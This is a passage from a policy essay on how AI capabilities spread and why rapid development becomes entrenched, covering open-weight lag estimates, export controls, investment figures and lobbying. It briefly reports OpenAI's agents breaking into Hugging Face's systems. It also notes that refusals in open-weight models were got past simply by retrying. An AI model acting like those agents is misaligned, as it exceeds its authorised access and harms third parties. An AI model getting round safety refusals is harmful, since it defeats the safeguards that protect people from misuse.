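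The old pledge also had a weakness, because it required the company to stop whatever anyone else did. Katzke and Futerman suggest an alternative, a credible promise to hold back if the other side does too. Where a mutual pause is stable, each side gives up little by making this promise, because neither commits to stopping alone. A condition about Anthropic's lead is different, because rivals who wanted to bring about a pause would first have to fall behind.

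## How capabilities spread, and why controls on them weaken

Even if the leading AI developers all stopped tomorrow, others could catch up. A follower can copy a leader's existing model or build an equivalent later, when that costs less. Controls on copying fail suddenly when somebody publishes or steals the model file, while controls on building tend to fail slowly because costs fall and the rules stay the same.

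### Copying a finished model

Someone who steals a model's weights can put copies all over the internet, whereas stealing a centrifuge yields only one machine. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on persuasion by AI, drew this contrast early. Weights can spread just as widely when a developer publishes them, and nobody can recall the copies. Nobody can recall a published training method either, though its readers still need chips, data and skill to use it.

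A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, fix safeguards that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers only had to try a few more times to get past the refusals.

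A government can cut off access to an AI model while it stays on its developer's servers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in Lawfare that the United States had previously applied export controls to the chips that train AI models, but never to a model. The order was clumsy, but it did cut off access. No government could have done the same to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released that month, once people had downloaded it.

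### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, in capability. This gives defenders a head start, because a software company with access to a closed model can use it to find and fix weaknesses before criminals can download an equally capable model.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In July 2026, AISI, which measured only hacking ability, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

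AISI's lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. On one simulated corporate network, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

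Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a Lyptus Research study using 291 tasks found a lag of 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, gives an earlier figure for general capability and a later one for hacking.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models |
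|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general capability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general capability | 4 months |
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap had narrowed, but Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly, and Epoch's October estimate for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range. The tests differ, so a difference of a month or two between them means little. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight developers would match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

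Open models can lag closed ones by only a few months and still score well below the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another composite of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported likewise came with an average gap of 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

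The tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's figure, the real lag would be closer to eight months. But the post also says that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret may run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes degrade performance.

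The lag in these figures is the time a well-funded follower needs to reproduce a capability and publish the result. Followers train their own models, sometimes partly on the outputs of closed models (distillation). Once the result is published, everybody else can copy it in hours.

### What a release settles

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible in the narrow sense that the developer cannot become their sole holder again. This does not imply that the danger is permanent or that restraint has become pointless, though people often infer one or the other.

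A released model stays the same while the world around it changes. One that can break into the software of 2026 becomes less useful to criminals as people repair that software. This gives only limited protection, because users can train the model further or connect it to better tools, and many defenders are slow. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI says that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week.

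Security fixes can even help attackers until users install them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so anyone could study them to learn where the unrepaired browsers were weak. People do not become less vulnerable to biological weapons as a model ages, unless someone builds better vaccines, detection and protective equipment.

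Hardware is another limit, since nobody can run a large model without chips. But AISI's cost estimates suggest that this does not stop small-scale misuse. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude models. A thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost $46,000, which a criminal gang could afford. A cloud company might notice and refuse the business, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year or less. Control over chips is therefore more likely to prevent very large operations, such as training a successor model or running a million copies at once, than a single attack. Its effect on large operations also depends on the chips already in place, which is a problem for any later slowdown.

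The publication of GLM-5.2 did not determine what Z.ai or anyone else would publish next. If, from 2027, the governments of all the countries with capable developers forbade them to publish anything stronger, everyone would keep the models of 2026 and could improve them somewhat, but later capabilities would stay with fewer holders. An irreversible release therefore does not make proliferation as a whole irreversible. Such a ban would be fragile, though, because a single developer outside it could permanently undo much of its effect. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also accepts that developers lose control of the models they publish, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

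### Whom does secrecy delay?

The benefit of keeping weights private depends on who has another way to get the same capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a closed model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain a small piece of software, often lack these routes. Opportunists will misuse a model only if it is easy to get.

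In the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at some random time. If it does so at a rate λ per year, its chance of still having none after t years is

e^(−λt).

This is also the share of the capability's usefulness that an immediate release would add, on average, at that date. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, a release would therefore have added 39 per cent of the full benefit for the adversaries, 50 per cent for the defenders, and almost all of it for opportunists, whose λ is close to 0. So secrecy may give a spy agency an advantage over the volunteers while still keeping the model from many petty criminals.

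Commey then compares controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with almost none. Each policy comes out best under some assumptions, and how often depends strongly on the range of numbers Commey allows. Commey's model is therefore useful mainly as a list of things to measure before a release. Commey also gives open-weight policies a separate one-off penalty because nobody can recall published weights. That is sensible, since a developer that wrongly withholds an AI model can still publish it later.

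An incident in July 2026 offers some support for openness. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, the company used one such model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thought this was overstated and said the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. The episode shows that a well-staffed AI company can benefit from an open model, but the more typical defenders Commey describes may lack the time or skill to do the same.

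Commey assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, but the most obvious substitute for a closed American model is now an open-weight Chinese one, which everyone can get on the same day. If all the groups catch up mainly through such releases, secrecy delays them by a similar amount, and much of the adversaries' supposed head start disappears. Commey acknowledges that the paper's model rules out shocks of this kind.

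### Building an equivalent at falling cost

A group that can't get hold of any weights can wait until training its own model becomes affordable. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) describes how this puts growing pressure on a system of controls. Each actor compares what a capability is worth to it with the cost of acquiring it. That cost tends to fall once someone has demonstrated the capability at the frontier, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. As more actors find the capability worth acquiring, a regime that tolerates only a few holders has to stop more of them. Enforcement may eventually require more than the regime can sustain, even if the rules stay the same.

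Sytsma does not treat this collapse as certain. A regime fails only when three conditions coincide, and governments have some power over two of them. Export controls and rules for cloud computing raise the cost of acquisition, which deters anyone who found the capability only just worth the price. A government that values it at a hundred times the price will probably pay anyway. Sytsma concludes that such tools can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently.

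How long controls delay the spread of a capability depends on how fast costs fall, and estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The uncertainty range was a halving every five to fourteen months, or an annual reduction of 1.8 to 5.3 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) put the results of many tests on one scale and estimated a reduction of about sixfold a year.

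Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gave much higher figures. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher estimated that the least compute any developer had used to reach a given test score fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how he averaged the results. He presented this as a quick analysis that might contain serious mistakes.

These studies measure different things. The first concerns how well a model predicts text after its main training. Test scores also reflect later training, which has improved greatly, and followers can learn from the outputs of stronger models. Scher's question is the most relevant to proliferation, because a follower wants the cheapest known way to reach a certain level, whoever found it. But his estimate is also the easiest to inflate, since developers can train small models to do well on popular tests. Threefold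 and sixfold seem reasonable for planning, as long as the plans don't depend on the true rate being that low.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to reproduce today, and that its cost falls by the same factor, g, every year. A control that multiplies the cost by k then delays every buyer by

ln k / ln g years.

| Annual fall in cost | Time until the cost is $10 million | Delay from a control that multiplies the cost by ten |
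|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 7 months |

The control causes the same one-time delay whether the starting price is a billion dollars or a million. To keep the price at a billion for good, governments would have to make the control three times as severe every year, or six times in the faster case. Falling costs act as the restoring force that an attractor state requires, because they gradually cancel the control's effect on the spread of the capability. This is still only a calculation, based on estimates of compute. A real project also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments, and those costs may fall more slowly. Cheaper chips, on the other hand, would make the total fall faster.

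The rate at which costs fall may depend on what the leaders do. If progress at the frontier cuts costs for followers, as in Kembery's "slipstream effect", halting that progress would slow the fall. If a halt reduced g from 6 to 3, the same tenfold control would delay followers by 2.1 years instead of 1.3. Nobody has measured such an effect, but if it exists, a vertical slowdown and a horizontal control would each make the other more valuable.

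### When enforcement falls behind

Another set of invented numbers illustrates Sytsma's enforcement problem. Suppose ten organisations would pay $1 billion for the capability, and the regime approves all ten. Each time the cost falls to a third, the number of organisations willing to pay it triples. If that happens every year, the regime has to stop 20 unapproved organisations after one year, 80 after two and 260 after three. If its inspectors can watch 100 of these, they fall behind after about 2.2 years.

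A control that multiplies the cost of the capability by ten delays by 2.1 years the moment when inspectors fall behind. Doubling the inspection budget delays it by only seven months if each new organisation costs as much to watch as the last. If inspectors could instead watch four times as many organisations for only twice the cost, doubling the budget would delay it by about fourteen months. This is why Sytsma recommends enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. The example also assumes that demand keeps growing. If fewer than 100 unapproved organisations ever wanted the capability at any price, the inspectors would never fall behind.

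Publication makes the outlook worse because once one organisation that can afford the capability publishes its weights, the rest no longer have to wait for the price to fall within their budgets. In the example, the cost falls to $100 million after 2.1 years. If a single organisation builds the model then and publishes it, somebody who could never have paid even $10 million has it the same week. The greatest concern for a regime is therefore the first capable developer that is willing to publish. At present, several such developers are large companies with government support, but there are few of them and they are much easier to find than a thousand small groups.

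Cheaper training helps the leaders as well as the followers, so the followers don't necessarily overtake them. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. An access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect lets everyone get more from the compute they already have. If efficiency triples, a group with $100 million can do what used to take $300 million, and a company with $10 billion can do what used to take $30 billion. The company will probably still be the first to discover new and dangerous capabilities.

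A lead in AI capability can protect people against some dangers but not others. In hacking, a stronger model can help find weaknesses before someone uses a weaker one to exploit them. But a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is no less dangerous because a better model exists elsewhere. The performance effect also means that the same advance can widen access and strengthen frontier models, so horizontal and vertical proliferation can have the same cause.

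### Smuggling, shell companies and substitutes

The example assumes that the tenfold control works perfectly, but real controls do not. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that American chip controls will mostly fail to slow Chinese AI if Washington relies on them alone, partly because of gaps in enforcement and smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which was before the US Congress when Chatham House wrote, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain where they are supposed to be.

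Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software have a weaker record than controls on goods. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, makes a related criticism of rules that name particular firms and countries. A company can set up a new subsidiary or buy through a reseller, and people who distil models can change their technique, while the list stays the same. The Atlantic Council still supports controls on frontier AI, but wants them to cover the whole market, including resellers and investors, and to require companies to disclose who owns them.

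A badly designed control can also push people towards models that nobody can monitor. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models the demand side, with users choosing between channels that society can monitor, such as a company's hosted service, and channels it cannot, such as downloaded weights. Raising the relative cost of one channel may steer people as intended, have little effect, or make uncontrolled proliferation worse.

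The prices AISI paid suggest that the last possibility is real. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude, the monitored service, was already more expensive, and an expensive identity check would have widened the gap. Many customers have other reasons to stay with a hosted service, such as better performance or support, so a small extra charge might not matter. But a policy that makes safe access slow and expensive could drive away the customers the authorities most want to monitor.

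### Buy time or adapt?

Some strategists want governments to control as many stages as possible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is mainly about a standoff between states over destabilising AI projects, but its section on non-proliferation proposes several defences against terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track AI chips and prevent smuggling, developers would protect the weights of potentially catastrophic models, and safeguards would stop rogue actors from using the dangerous abilities of models they can reach. Each defence covers some failures of the others, though only chip controls would do much to hinder a foreign developer that intends to publish its own weights.

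Sytsma expects the models themselves to become ungovernable sooner or later, and argues that governments should use the delay that controls provide to protect the scarce inputs that turn a capability into harm. Biology is the best example, because a person with an excellent model still needs physical materials to make a pathogen, and suppliers can check who is buying them. RAND (2026) set out nine measures against biological attacks that use AI. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of biological materials and their buyers. Another three are meant to deter attackers through early warning, better ways to trace an attack and a rapid response to outbreaks. The last two are monitoring AI models for misuse and sharing warning signs.

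RAND expects different measures to work against different actors. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, but a state programme can work around most barriers and is more likely to respond to the risk of getting caught. Restricting inputs is also less suited to dangers such as hacking, which requires little more than a computer and an internet connection, so there is hardly any scarce input to guard.

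In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues for relying mainly on adaptation. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and thinks society should use this time to strengthen its defences. She argues that preventing the spread altogether would require increasingly intrusive control as costs fell, because the authorities would have to watch more and more people. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre that favours free markets, also prefers defensive uses of AI in *You Can't Export Control the Future*.

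Toner and Sytsma disagree less than their titles suggest. Both expect cheap models to spread eventually, and both want governments to use the time before that happens. Toner's worry about intrusive control is close to Sytsma's account of a growing enforcement burden. They disagree about whether delaying the spread for longer is worth the drawbacks. That depends partly on how much surveillance and concentrated power a longer delay would require, and partly on how good the defences could become.

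*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) argues that restricting a capability is more likely to be justified when the harm is large, when later interventions would not work well enough, and when governments can target the restriction narrowly. It gives the example of nuclear weapons, whose spread states try to limit because they are hard to defend against. By these criteria, a model that helps with routine hacking is a poor candidate for strict control, because defenders can use it too. There is a better case for controlling a model that could guide a novice through building a pandemic virus, at least until screening and outbreak response have improved. Toner's argument concerns misuse, and it is a weaker answer to the fear that developers will lose control of their own systems, because no supplier of materials would be in a position to stop such a system from doing damage, and society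 may not get a second chance to adapt.

The length of the buffer is a problem for anyone who relies on it alone. Open-weight models follow the frontier by about four months, and RAND says that some of its safeguards will take years to build. Toner can reply that defenders should begin before the capability appears, and that some dangerous uses will take longer to spread than the models do. Even so, extra time helps only if defenders use it. Commey's model allows a rough calculation. Selected defenders get a model first and need, on average, 1/μ years to put protection in place. The chance that a typical defender finishes before the public gets the model at time τ, and before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, is

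μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With Commey's λ of 0.95, defenders who need six months on average (μ = 2) have a 42 per cent chance of finishing in time if the window lasts four months. A one-year window raises the chance to 64 per cent, and even a window that never closed would raise it only to 68 per cent, because some adversaries would find their own way in. If the defenders worked twice as fast, their chance with a four-month window would be 65 per cent. The six-month figure is invented, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they suggest that a government with a limited budget should compare the cost of a longer delay with the cost of helping hospitals and small firms update their systems.

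Most proposals combine delay and defence. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time, and to speed up technologies that help society withstand disruption. They would avoid slowing the spread of existing AI and restrict only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. Kembery, whose thesis stressed how hard it is for regulators to see proliferation, similarly thought the benefits of wide access were immense and worth pursuing if society could do so without taking irresponsible risks.

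Some defences also require countries to coordinate. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the United States can regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, even though it cannot stop the spread abroad. A country can also repair its own hospitals' software without other countries' agreement. But RAND found that several of the biological measures it examined lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. A buyer whom American suppliers turn away can order from a country where nobody checks.

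## How investment, dependence and political interests entrench rapid development

A government that tried to slow AI development in 2026 would face opposition from people whose plans depend on it. Technology companies are building data centres before they know how much customers will pay, so they and their investors need the market to grow. Customers reorganise their work around AI, and governments start to count on it for economic growth and military strength. All of these groups would lose something if development slowed, and how much of an obstacle this creates depends on how easily they could later undo their current commitments.

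### How petrol cars became hard to replace

Fossil fuels are a well-studied comparison. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, asked why industrial countries kept burning so much coal and oil when cleaner technology was available and sometimes cheaper. He argued that energy technologies, the firms that sold them and the institutions around them had grown up together and helped keep one another in place. The car is one of his main examples.

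In 1885, petrol looked like the least promising way to power a car because its engines were noisy, complicated and dangerous. But petrol was a cheap by-product of making kerosene, and steam cars suffered when the horse troughs that supplied their water closed. A petrol car won a race in 1895, which led the manufacturer Olds to switch to petrol. Mass production then cut prices, and increasing returns of the kind Arthur modelled widened petrol's lead.

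Other industries soon had money at stake. Rubber, glass and asphalt companies supplied the cars and roads, while petrol stations and motels served the drivers. Companies mostly invest their own earnings, which provided nearly 90 per cent of American investment capital between 1952 and 1995, so profits from petrol cars went into making better petrol cars. Universities set up departments of highway engineering. Cement makers, road builders and rubber companies lobbied for public roads, and the government built them. Better roads made cars more useful, which increased car sales and enlarged the lobby.

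Anyone who wanted to replace the petrol engine then had to deal with all these groups at once. Unruh considered the condition persistent but not permanent, and argued in a later paper that escaping it might require forces from outside the system.

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) argues that similar conditions support path dependence in AI: concentrated power, weak governance, market pressure and secrecy. Its evidence is a literature review and six interviews, which give little indication of how strong the effect is. The financial accounts of the largest technology companies give a better indication.

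### Capital committed before the revenue arrives

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, much of it in AI chips and data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiled this total from the companies' statements. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
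|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |

As recently as July, Microsoft had planned to spend $175 billion. It lowered the figure because other companies delivered capacity late. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

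Alphabet has also signed contracts for years ahead. Its purchase commitments and similar obligations stood at $811 billion at the end of June, according to Chang (2026), in *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*. By the end of September, the purchase commitments alone had reached $924 billion, more than four times what the company plans to invest this year. They cover chips, servers and electricity, as well as video rights. Alphabet's quarterly report also shows $130.5 billion of leases that have not yet started and $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. The guarantees would be especially difficult in a slowdown, because Alphabet would have to pay when its own business was suffering.

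Revenue is growing fast but has not caught up with spending. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter, or about $123 billion at an annual rate, though that figure is unaudited and includes ordinary cloud services as well as AI. Alphabet as a whole spent $9.1 billion more in the quarter than its business generated, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Unruh's car makers mostly reinvested their own profits, whereas Alphabet now also uses outside investors' money, which gives more people a stake in its success.

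These investments will pay off only if the market keeps growing. Amazon thinks its cloud business can grow by more than 40 per cent in each of 2027 and 2028. Meta told investors that its Muse models were very expensive to run, but that costs would fall tenfold within a year and Muse would become profitable once its revenue sources were large enough.

A sensible company should ignore money already spent when deciding whether to continue, but that spending does affect how much the company would lose under a ban. *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) points out that the owner of a power plant that closes early can lose both the unrecovered part of the investment and the profits expected afterwards.

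In a hypothetical example, a company can buy servers for $100 billion that will last six years and earn $25 billion a year after running costs. Ignoring interest, it will get back $150 billion, a profit of $50 billion. If the government bans the use of such servers before the purchase, the company loses the $50 billion profit it expected. If the ban comes the day after, the company loses the full $150 billion in expected earnings, so it has three times as much reason to fight the ban. The potential loss then shrinks by $25 billion a year and is back to $50 billion after four years.

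But companies keep buying servers. If this one bought the same number every year, its servers would have an average of 3.5 years of use left. If its purchases had been growing by 84 per cent a year, most of its servers would be new and the average would be 5 years. A boom therefore keeps the potential loss high, although it would fall by about 60 per cent within three years if purchases stopped.

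The example assumes a ban on any use of the servers. A halt to training new frontier models would do less damage, because the company could still earn money by running existing ones.

Investors worry that companies will overspend, but also that they will fall behind rivals, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. In October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 per cent in a day, partly because search advertising had disappointed. Oracle's rose by nearly 11 per cent after it said it would limit its outside funding, as the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in *„Cash is king” în cursa AI* (2026). Such investors may force a company to spend less, but they want better returns, which a company would not provide if it gave up its best product for safety.

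### What customers could still do without AI

The evidence that customers depend on AI is weaker than the evidence on spending. Alphabet has a backlog of $567.7 billion in revenue from unfulfilled contracts, and Microsoft's chief executive says more companies are moving from experiments to long-term contracts. These accounts come from sellers, and they reflect what customers expect to need, which may be more than they end up needing. Some of the demand also comes from inside the industry, including $16.8 billion of Alphabet's backlog from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a stake.

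A customer depends on AI in a stronger sense when it can no longer do the work in the old way. For example, a tax office might use AI to answer letters and not replace the clerks who retire. At the start, it could have kept its clerks by declining the system. To stop using AI five years later, it would have to recruit and train new clerks while letters piled up. This is hysteresis on a small scale, and it would be worse if colleges had since stopped training clerks.

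Dependence of this kind makes it much harder to withdraw AI systems that people already use, but it is a weaker argument against a vertical slowdown. If developers stopped training more capable models, the tax office could keep using the one it had. Those who had paid for future growth, such as shareholders in AI companies, would lose the most. Cyber-defence is an exception, because a security firm may need a better model than attackers have, and attackers could catch up while development was paused.

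### Governments and lobbies

In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says that leading China in AI is one of America's national security interests. American forces already use AI in their operations. CNAS adds that a rival with a large share of the world's AI market could use other countries' dependence as economic leverage. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

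National security also helped to entrench the car. During the Second World War, the US government invested more than $30 billion in the domestic car industry, and it later justified building highways on security grounds. Military use of AI makes reversal politically harder, because a slowdown that rivals do not share can look like disarmament.

Governments also hope for economic growth from AI. CNAS reports that some leaders of AI companies predict growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year, while economists tend to be more cautious. Even a forecast that later proves wrong can make restraint harder, because a government that has promised the growth would have to explain why it is giving that growth up.

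AI companies and their investors also spend money on politics. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund for the 2026 elections, with commitments of more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on the safety of frontier models. The initial sum was about a seven-thousandth of what the four largest investors plan to spend in 2026, so the industry could easily afford more, but even a small part of the fund could decide a single candidate's race. Such spending makes it riskier for individual politicians to vote for restraint.

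AI companies are divided over regulation, and the industry does not always get the policies it wants. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry had wanted the ban.

### How AI differs from coal and cars

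AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than a coal-fired power station, which can run for more than 50 years. Alphabet assigns its servers a useful life of six years. In the third quarter, it spent about 65 per cent of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres with useful lives of seven to 40 years.

Seto and colleagues report that the world's existing power plants would emit 307 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if each ran for 40 years, but only 98 billion if each ran for 20. AI hardware has a shorter lifetime than power plants, so by this measure AI should be much easier to reverse.

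Technologies with short lives can still be hard to displace. Petrol cars don't last as long as coal plants, but Seto and colleagues cite an estimate that displacing them early would require a carbon price above $1,000 a tonne, compared with at most $100 for coal. They link the high figure partly to the dominance of petrol cars in a large and growing market. When a car wears out, its owner usually buys another that uses the same roads and petrol stations. An AI company with a building, a power supply, software and trained staff has similar reasons to replace its old chips with new ones. The short lives of chips give the company frequent chances to stop, but it would still need a reason to do so.

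AI also has few suppliers. CNAS finds that the industry is already concentrated, both in chips and data centres and in models. By contrast, about 1,900 American firms were making petrol vehicles in the 1890s, and three companies did not hold 90 per cent of the domestic market until 1955. AI's concentration helps regulators, who have fewer companies to watch and can use the chip supply as a point of control. But a small number of rich companies can easily organise to lobby, and CNAS warns that the government may lose power over a provider that becomes too big to fail.

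The most important difference from fossil fuels may be that rapid AI development has no substitute. Electricity from a wind turbine is the same to the customer as electricity from coal, and turbine makers have good reason to lobby for climate policy. A slowdown does not give customers the better AI models they want, and it has no comparable industry to lobby for it. In this respect, rapid AI development may be harder to dislodge than fossil fuels.

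### Could people lose the ability to change course?

The obstacles described so far make people less willing to slow down. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people might also lose the ability to do so. Economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, who can strike, and governments need the cooperation of taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over this work, companies and governments can ignore people with fewer consequences.

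People could lose political influence even if no AI system seizes power. Each employer or ministry replaces people with AI because its competitors do, and the changes reinforce one another. For instance, a company that earns more from AI can buy more political influence, and a state that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to listen to workers who want AI restricted. The public might then want a slowdown more than ever but have no effective way to demand it. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become irreversible.

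A sceptic can reply that people who lose their jobs keep their legal right to decide. Pensioners do little paid work, and politicians still compete for their votes. Jedlička's criticism of similar scenarios suggests that people would also see the change coming and could resist it. If AI systems reliably served their users, citizens might even become better at defending their interests.

The reply is convincing for the present, when no economy could run without its workers, but less so for a distant future in which one might. Pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's labour, and strikes lose their force once employers can do without the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues therefore give a reason to expect reversal to become harder, but they do not show that it is already impossible.

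### Public opinion, data centres and Congress

In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right, and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

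Similar opinions have not held back investment in the past. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8 per cent to speed it up. The poll came from a think tank that favours caution and asked a different question, so it cannot show whether concern has changed since. In September 2025, Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) reported that 57 per cent rated the risks to society as high, while 25 per cent rated the benefits as high. Meanwhile, the four largest investors spent nearly as much in one quarter of 2026 as in all of 2024. CNAS points out that Americans have also disliked social media companies for years, but little regulation has followed.

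Voters who want AI development to slow down may find it hard to turn their concern into policy, because they cannot easily tell whom to vote for. In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but few people thought either party was better at handling it.

Local opponents of data centres have a clearer target, and their fights have become prominent in the 2026 election campaign. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer then pursued the project outside the city. Such refusals raise costs and cause delays, but they limit the total computing capacity built only if most other suitable places also refuse. The objections also tend to be about water, power and noise, which a company can sometimes address without building less.

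Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before release. Such a law could delay a dangerous model, while the Chip Security Act is meant to control where chips go and would do little to slow domestic companies. Bills are weak evidence that policy will change, but together with the Senate's 99–1 vote they suggest that the industry's lobby does not yet control the outcome.

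### Would an investment bust help?

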